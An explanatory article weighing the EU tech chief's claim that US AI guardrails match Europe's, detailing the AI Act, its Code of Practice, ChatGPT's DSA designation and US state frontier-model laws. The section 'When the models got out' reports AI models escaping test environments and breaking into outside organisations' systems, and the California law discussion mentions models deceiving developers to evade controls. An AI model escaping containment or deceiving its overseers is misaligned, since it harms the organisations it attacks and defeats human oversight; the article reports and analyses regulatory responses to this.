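# The EU tech chief's claim that AI guardrails are coming to the United States

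## What Henna Virkkunen said in Chapel Hill

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, is the EU's most senior technology official. In September 2026, at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, she told reporters that Europe and the United States differ less over technology rules than they appear to. She argued that Europe writes its rules in advance, while American safeguards tend to come from state laws and court cases. Headline writers turned this into the claim that AI guardrails are coming to the United States whether its government wants them or not. A guardrail here means any binding or practical limit on how people build, release or use an AI system, whatever its legal source.

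The Commission is the EU's executive branch. It proposes EU laws, which the member states' governments and the European Parliament then amend and adopt, and it enforces some of them itself. The two that matter most here are the 2024 AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Act places stricter duties on companies whose AI systems or models pose greater risks. The DSA covers online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for the largest.

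Virkkunen took her post in 2024, after ten years as a member of the European Parliament, according to the European Commission. Before that she was a minister and member of parliament in Finland. In written answers to the European Parliament before her appointment, she promised to focus on enforcing the EU's existing digital laws. In June 2026 the German news report *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026), citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, described her new task of drawing Washington into a dialogue about EU proceedings against US companies. A small gap between the EU and US systems would make that task easier, which is a reason to look closely at her exact words, although she may still be right about the gap.

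### The meeting

The G20 brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and the United States leads it in 2026. The US Department of Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the G20 Innovation Ministerial at the Carolina Inn on 1 and 2 September. According to the International Trade Administration's *Press Registration for the G20 Innovation Ministerial is Open* (2026), the hosts wanted to identify policy principles that promote innovation in AI and other emerging technologies, and to strengthen public support for them.

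Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that G20 members and guest countries sent their technology and trade ministers. Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI standards. Technology executives, including Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI, spoke in favour of light regulation. About 150 students, former employees and local activists demonstrated outside, according to ABC11's *Protesters gather outside Carolina Inn during G20 forum* (2026).

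*OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs to speak at tech-focused G20 meeting* (Singh and Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official had told Reuters before the meeting that the US would ask members to sign a non-binding agreement on a light-touch approach to AI. The US largely got this on 2 September, when the ministers adopted the Carolina Principles, which favour existing sector-by-sector rules over new ones written for each technology. "We had all 20 countries agree," said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20's leaders are due to take up the principles formally at their summit in Florida, which Deccan Herald's *US to host G20 finance meeting in North Carolina* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

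As a G20 member, the EU joined this consensus while keeping the AI Act. The text allows this. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement Pillars*, the ministers ask each member to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over how it governs new technologies.

### Three interviews

Virkkunen spoke to at least three news organisations around the meeting: the French agency AFP, Bloomberg and the American outlet Axios. Her message varied slightly between them.

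Virkkunen played down the differences between Brussels and Washington when she spoke to AFP on 2 September. The agency published the story in English as *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). The French version, Boursorama's *Régulation de la tech* (2026), quotes her in its headline as calling the differences "pas si grandes" (not so big) and summarises her reasoning that American courts end up getting from companies what Europe imposes on them.

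The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* gives a fuller English version of the remark. She said the differences "are not so big when we look at it in practice". Europe has "regulation in advance", while in the United States the rules "are often coming with the court cases". The Next Web credits the interview to Axios, but the Axios article does not contain those sentences. They closely match AFP's French headline, so AFP is the likelier origin. The Next Web also reports her saying that there are hundreds of state-level rules, apart from the court cases. It paraphrases that number and does not list the rules, so the number is best read as "a great many".

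Commission officials also argue that a company in Europe faces one set of rules across all the member states. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs and migration, made the case for European rules at a conference in San Francisco in April. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) contrasted the EU's consistency across member states with a fragmented, state-by-state approach in America. This argument is somewhat at odds with the claim that the US has similar protections, which may be true only in some states if American rules differ from state to state.

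In an interview with Bloomberg after the meeting, Virkkunen welcomed the opportunities AI creates but warned of new threats, notably a recent run of attacks by rogue AI models, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*. She thought governments would have to coordinate closely on "how we prepare for these kind of risks". She added, "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries".

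The position Virkkunen described to Bloomberg is more modest than the one AFP reported. She said the two governments share a concern, but they have not yet agreed on how to address it. If they already had the same protections, they would have less left to coordinate. Her response to US restrictions earlier in the summer is consistent with this reading. In June the US temporarily barred foreign access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was among the strictest limits any government has imposed on AI. Virkkunen did not think the export controls were the right approach, according to *EU-Kommissarin kritisiert US-KI-Exportbeschränkungen* (2026).

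Axios' *EU tech chief* quotes Virkkunen at the greatest length. "In the USA the culture is different," she said, explaining that change there often comes through court cases but often involves "very similar concerns". She did not see the contrast as "so like black and white". She also talked about making Europe "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses, which could narrow the gap from the European side. The EU agreed in May to delay some of the AI Act's obligations, and The Next Web suggests this may partly explain why she can call the difference small.

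Axios also asked about testing AI models before their release. Virkkunen said the EU was working on a "blueprint" and discussing it with partners in the G7, the group of large advanced democracies. The US government already had a voluntary arrangement for reviewing some advanced models before their public release, while the EU was still working out its own framework. This is an exception to the usual picture, in which only Europe has rules for AI.

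### What the headlines added

The word "inevitable" appears in the Axios headline but not in Virkkunen's quoted remarks. She describes how American rules come about, in the present tense, and makes no forecast. She did say "anyway" to Axios, about the two sides ending up with similar things. The Next Web's headline applies the word to guardrails arriving in the United States, and its article opens with the stronger claim that they will arrive whatever the current administration says about them. No quotation from her supports that prediction.

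"Guardrails" is also the reporters' term. To a large extent "AI" is too, which matters more. In both the AFP and the Axios versions, her comparison of courts with advance rules is about technology in general. The most obvious American example that week was Meta's settlement with state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, which is a social media case. It may well show how American law will come to treat AI products, but that needs to be argued, and she did not argue it in the published quotations.

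She also did not tell any of the three that other countries will follow Europe's model. She came closest in a June interview at a technology conference in Rio de Janeiro, when she talked about the EU's influence with like-minded countries such as Brazil, which is a much smaller claim. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) is based on that interview.

Her emphasis had also shifted over the year. In a January interview for *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules* (Grobe, 2026), she accepted that the EU and the US disagreed about digital rules and asked them to treat the disagreement with respect. By September she was questioning how big the differences were in practice. These positions are compatible, since two governments can disagree on principle and still produce similar results.

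### Rules in advance and liability after harm

Her argument depends on the distinction between advance (*ex ante*) regulation and liability after harm (*ex post*). Advance regulation sets rules that a company must meet before or while it offers a product, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Liability after harm requires a company to pay or change its conduct once a court finds it responsible for an injury or it accepts responsibility in a settlement.

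Suppose a city's building code sets how much weight a balcony must bear. An inspector checks the drawings and then the finished work, and the owner cannot rent out the flats until the inspector signs off. A builder who skimps on the beams can be fined even if nobody has fallen and the balcony would have stood for a century.

Suppose a second city has no building code and leaves the beams to the builder's judgement. A balcony collapses, and an injured tenant sues. The tenant has to show that the builder was careless and that the carelessness caused the collapse. The court awards damages, or the builder settles and agrees to reinforce every other balcony it has built. Its competitors and their insurers read about the case, and soon most builders in town are buying thicker beams.

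After a few years the balconies in the two cities might be equally strong, which is roughly what Virkkunen says has happened across the Atlantic. But the comparison also shows what her version leaves out, which is that somebody in the second city had to fall before builders there made the balconies stronger, and that they will keep using thick beams only as long as they expect to lose in court.

Neither the United States nor Europe relies on only one method. A US state law that tells companies what to do before they release a product is advance regulation, like the building code. So the hundreds of state rules that Virkkunen reportedly counted are evidence that parts of America use Europe's method, and they give little support to the idea that courts achieve the same result by other means. European regulators also impose fines after the event, but they do so because a company broke a rule,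 and they do not need an injured person to bring the case.

Some observers think the difference is about more than timing. IAPP's *Europe must drastically adapt enforcement strategy against big tech*, an opinion article from an association of privacy professionals, contrasts European law, which starts from fundamental rights, with American regulation, which starts from harm. It calls the two approaches "diametrically opposite", which is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's "not so big". The disagreement arises partly because the article compares what the laws are for, while Virkkunen compares what companies end up doing.

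### Four claims in one

"The US is ending up with the same guardrails" combines several claims that could be true or false independently of each other, and four are worth testing.

The easiest claim to establish is that the United States has AI guardrails at all. One real example is enough, and the June export controls would do. Axios lists executive actions, voluntary frameworks and national security restrictions, as well as state laws and lawsuits. Establishing this claim therefore shows little, though it does rule out the oversimplified view that Europe regulates AI and America doesn't.

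The next part of the claim is that these guardrails address the same concerns as Europe's. Virkkunen's quoted words support this part most directly. Echikson (2026), in *US Courts Emerge as Tech's Sheriff*, an analysis for the Center for European Policy Analysis, similarly finds a "surprising transatlantic consensus" on reining in technology companies, and names children's safety online and the companies' power as the shared worries. Neither worry is specific to AI. A proper test would check whether an American guardrail addresses each danger that the AI Act covers. If the IAPP article is right about rights and harms, the gaps should appear where a practice infringes someone's rights without causing an injury that a court can measure.

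It is harder to say whether the guardrails protect people to a comparable degree. Both sides have worried about privacy for decades, but that shared concern has not led to comparable protection. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026) points out that the United States still has no stand-alone federal privacy statute and relies on a patchwork of state law. The EU and the US are on their third agreement for moving personal data across the Atlantic, because European judges found the protection under the first two inadequate and struck them down. The third depends on American oversight bodies, and the Trump administration removed three members of one of them in January 2025.

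The comparison can also reflect badly on Europe. After the Meta settlement, former EU commissioner Thierry Breton called on the EU to enforce its own law, observing that the DSA already covers 9 of the settlement's 12 measures, according to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2026). That overlap seems to strongly support Virkkunen, but if the EU leaves its rules unenforced while a settlement changes the product in America, American teenagers are better protected, at least for a while. So "comparable" has to refer to the protections users actually get, which a count of matching provisions can't establish.

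The boldest claim is that American guardrails will last regardless of what the federal government prefers. It made the headlines, but it is the claim with the least support in Virkkunen's own words. The federal preference is clear enough. When a reporter asked Lutnick whether the administration would take a heavier hand in regulating AI, he answered "No, the opposite", according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026). How much that preference matters depends on where a guardrail comes from. Congress can override state laws (preemption). A voluntary review lasts only as long as both the company and the officials want it. A private lawsuit over an injury doesn't need White House approval, and a signed settlement binds the company for its term.

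Whether other countries copy Europe is a separate question from all of these. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad, which happens when companies apply them worldwide or other governments imitate them. But an American jury that punishes a company for hurting a child is applying American law, and its members may not know about the AI Act. The United States could match every European protection without copying any of them from Europe. Showing that copying had occurred would require an example of a legislature that took its text from EU law, or a company that built a feature for Europe and then kept it on everywhere else.

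## How the EU sets AI rules in advance

For AI, Europe's "regulation in advance" mostly means the AI Act. Apart from a short list of bans, the Act has two main sets of rules. One applies to AI systems according to their use, so software that ranks job applicants faces stricter requirements than a spam filter. The other applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots and AI agents. Lawmakers originally meant to regulate only the uses. They added the rules for models after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, a guide from the broadcaster Euronews (Bertuzzi, 2026).

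The Act's rules for models now apply, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Most of the rules for high-risk uses don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July. The result of a comparison with the United States therefore depends on which of these two sets of rules it uses.

### One model's route through the Act

Suppose an American company trains a language model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of words it learns from). A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in a training run as six operations per parameter per token:

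6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The EU classifies the model largely by that total. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this model's training took 3.6 times that number. Systemic risk means, roughly, the possibility that a very capable model will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A much smaller model would still count as general-purpose, with lighter duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the rough starting point for general-purpose models at 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

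Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. Under the Act, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

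The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. So the Commission may hear about the model while it is still in training, possibly months before customers can use it.

Some duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must document how it built, trained and tested the model, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

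Because the imaginary model is over the threshold, its provider has four further duties under Article 55:

- It must test the model, including by having people attack it to find weaknesses.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

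The Commission's list of large-scale dangers includes incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, harmful manipulation of people, and threats to their fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The company can release its model without the Commission's permission, and no official has to test it first. In this respect the Act is weaker than the building code in the balcony example, where the owner had to wait for an inspector to sign off. The company must be able to show how it met its duties if the AI Office asks. The "blueprint" for pre-release testing that Virkkunen described to Axios would bring the EU closer to real inspection, but it is still a plan.

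Bertuzzi expects that some of the most advanced models may launch in the EU a few weeks later than elsewhere, while companies finish complying with the rules.

### The Code of Practice

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks doesn't specify how many tests a provider must run, or how bad a result has to be before it should hold a model back. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, gives more detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

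Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that states in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It evaluates each model against that framework and sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents, which the Act leaves vague. An initial report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days if someone has died, and fifteen days for other serious harms.

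Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. A company that follows the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while one that stays out has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Signing mostly spares a company from having to make that case, and it gives the Commission a common standard for judging compliance.

Bertuzzi notes that most leading Western AI companies signed the code, but Meta did not. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta's models are still subject to the Act.

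### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them until 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

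The Commission can now demand documents and information. If what it receives is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint outside experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code. Before demanding access, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards. If they find a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

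Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €100 million in sales could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. A company with €40 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.2 billion. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story carried in Dunya News, gives a ceiling of 7%, but that is the Act's maximum for banned practices and doesn't apply to the duties of model providers.

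It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people for the job. Before the office's new powers began, the Commission told the European Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people. Outside experts can help, but the companies they would be checking can pay much more for the same skills.

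The US government's reaction may matter as much as the headcount. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's competition rules for large digital companies.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak's report appeared on 26 August, before the 1 September date that The Next Web gives for the requests. Virkkunen later confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies were among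 the recipients.

The questions dealt mostly with safety and copyright. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got an extra set about their Article 55 duties. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how providers protect their models against security threats, whether they let independent outsiders test them, and how they monitor the models after release. Mätzler infers from the questions that the AI Office expected companies to have already worked out whether their models are general-purpose and carry systemic risk, prepared the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

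The Commission can send a request of this kind to dozens of companies without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. A formal investigation, by contrast, concerns a particular company and a suspected breach, and it can end in a finding against that company and a fine. The 30-odd requests are therefore evidence that the Commission has started supervising, but not evidence that anyone broke the law.

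The requests were also titled "Simple request for information", which may be a legal term. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, whereas it must answer a request made by formal decision. One draft of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act made the same distinction, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. But Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that answering would become mandatory in August, and the Act's original text allows a fine for ignoring a request. A company that didn't answer would risk a fine and give the AI Office a reason to move on to an evaluation.

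### What the digital omnibus postponed and changed

On 27 July 2026, an amending law delayed a large part of the AI Act six days before it was due to start applying. The law is part of the "digital omnibus" on AI, the EU's package to simplify the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the changes, puts the delay for high-risk systems at 16 months for uses listed in the Act and 12 months for AI built into regulated products.

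The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. The regulated products include medical devices, machinery and toys. In both cases the company behind the system will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act's main dates now look like this:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
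|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI for sexual images of real people without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
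| Duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers explained the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules in the law itself, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national bodies that would check them. Those are real problems, since a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But a job applicant rejected by software in 2026 has to rely on older data protection and discrimination laws, because the high-risk rules have been enacted and have a start date but don't yet apply.

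Some changes go beyond timing. The omnibus replaced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough with a duty to take measures to support that understanding. The original duty had applied since February 2025, so the online guide slightly overstates the case when it says the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A feature that exists only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies. The Commission can also lift particular requirements for a product when another EU law already gives equivalent protection.

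The new bans respond to AI-made child sexual abuse material and to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. Companies may not sell a system for making either kind of material. They also may not sell a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material. Companies may still develop the underlying technical ability, and users break the law only if they set out to make the material. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, confirms that the bans took effect on 2 December.

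The omnibus left the core duties for frontier models in place. This matters for Virkkunen's argument because the EU has delayed its rules most in areas where American discrimination and consumer law already offers some remedy, rather than for frontier models, where the United States has relied on voluntary arrangements with a few companies.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act's rules for models mainly address large-scale dangers. They offer less protection against the harm a chatbot could do to a lonely teenager through what it says. The Digital Services Act (DSA) may prove more relevant to that kind of harm.

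On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in the category before. The Commission argues in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web.

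The designation also requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT creates. Under the DSA, these risks include illegal content, harm to minors, effects on users' physical and mental well-being, and threats to fundamental rights, elections and public security. According to PPC Land, OpenAI must assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It must also undergo independent audits every year, publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows, and give approved researchers access to data. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for model providers.

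OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The Commission says the deadline is January 2027, while PPC Land reports that it is the end of December 2026. Either way, ChatGPT's extra duties were not yet binding in early December.

How far the rules will extend into ChatGPT is uncertain. The Commission gains the power to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and "any related system", but people use ChatGPT for many things that look nothing like search. A teenager who confides in it for an hour may never trigger a web search. OpenAI could argue that such a conversation isn't part of the search engine, and the Commission would probably answer that users experience ChatGPT as one product with one set of risks.

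The Commission has already issued fines under the DSA, but slowly. It designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. If a case against ChatGPT took as long from designation to fine, a decision would come around the end of August 2028. The Commission can also investigate an AI product that is built into a platform it has already designated. It did this in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot in the social network X.

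### When the models got out

In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments and broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. These incidents closely resemble two systemic risks that the AI Act lists, loss of control and cyber offence. They also exposed a possible gap in the law, because the models were still in testing.

The Commission's first public answers were confident. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. Soares reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could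 catch up, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

Virkkunen took the same position on 9 October, when she told Reuters that the existing rules could deal with rogue AI systems because they cover a model's whole life cycle. She rejected complaints from some technology companies that the Act was already out of date, arguing that lawmakers had planned for change by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring.

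Several lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these cases. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needs an update to cover technology that is still in testing.

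The Commission has two replies. It told Soares that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The rule on early notification partly supports this reading, since it would make little sense for companies to report models in training if the Act did not apply to them until release. The narrower reply came from an unnamed official, who told Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. OpenAI's incident affected customers in the EU, which would satisfy that condition. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

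These replies are hard to reconcile. If the duties begin with the training run, the Commission shouldn't need to wait for an escape before enforcing them. If they begin only when a model affects the market, the companies had no enforceable duty under the Act to build a secure test environment, which is where advance rules would have been useful.

The wording of Article 2 offers some support to both sides. Its exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model loose on the internet is in the real world. But the Act defines that phrase as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental break-out doesn't easily fit that definition. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned before the incident that the Act fits poorly with how AI researchers work. Gianmarco Gori, a legal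 researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is a product law built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

That design also limits the remedies. The Commission's strongest tools are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which have little effect on one that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the fault or moved on to a different model. He thought regulators should spell out what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting off internet access until the company has solved its safety problems.

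Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an escape in May. The reporting duty already applied then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. OpenAI disclosed its best-known breach in July, also before the enforcement powers began, and that timing may give the company a further argument against any penalty. Whether the Act required the May report also depends on whether it covers accidents in testing, which is disputed.

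Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act and wants stronger enforcement, told Soares that the legal powers exist but the AI Office needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use them. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi in August that she feared dramatic cyber incidents would absorb the Commission's limited resources, leaving little attention for discrimination and other threats to people's rights.

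The Commission has moved carefully since then. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen confirmed, without naming the companies, that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. One question was whether providers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

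On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January, and the officials involved wanted to know more about the breaches and whether any victims were based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Under that theory, the Commission could focus on how the companies prepared, without having to prove that an escaped model had entered the market. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies.

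## US state AI laws and the attempts to override them

American states have hundreds of AI rules, as Virkkunen reportedly said, if every enacted law that deals with AI counts. Few of them resemble the AI Act, and most restrict a single practice, such as making fake sexual images of someone or letting software decide an insurance claim. Three states have passed broad safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, but so far only California's has taken effect. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have been trying to override the state laws that are most like Europe's.

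### Counting the laws

The Center on Technology Policy at New York University regularly publishes a count of state AI laws. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, its director, Babwah Brennen (2026), found that states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026, for a total of 268. The centre counts laws on data centres separately.

*2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counts 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 144, or about one in eight, became law. In 2024, states enacted 99 of 634. Claims that states have more than a thousand AI measures therefore mostly count bills that failed or are still pending.

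The trackers disagree because they define an AI law differently. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* describes its list as a combination of many clients' ideas of what AI is. The law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) listed just over 160 state AI laws in total that December, about as many as the NYU centre found for 2025 alone. IAPP tracks only bills that govern private companies' use of AI across many industries, so its list is much shorter.

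Some of the narrow laws cover subjects the AI Act doesn't. Babwah Brennen mentions new limits in Connecticut and Nebraska on AI-driven pricing, for which the AI Act has no specific rule. He also found at least six new laws in 2026 on how health insurers use AI. But none of these would require a developer to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities. The few laws that cover the same subjects as the AI Act help show whether American protections are "very similar" to European ones, as Virkkunen told Axios.

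### Frontier-model laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

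The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model above took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so its provider would have all of the EU's duties for the riskiest models but none of California's, unless further training nearly tripled the total. Most of California's duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

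A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses its own thresholds, but the law requires it to "comply with" the framework it publishes, so the state attorney general can enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It may not make materially false statements about the risks or punish employees who report serious dangers.

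California's law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that harmed a thousand teenagers in separate incidents would not meet this definition. The EU's list of systemic risks overlaps with California's but also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

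California's law is also narrow about which incidents a company must report. If a model escaped and broke into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, the developer would have to tell the state only if someone was injured, the harm was catastrophic, or the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting any serious cybersecurity breach.

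California's law is clearer than the AI Act about models that companies use only internally. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. It must also send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. European lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market.

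New York originally went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators agreed to replace much of the text with California's, and the ban on unsafe releases disappeared. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) keeps a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and oversee New York's law.

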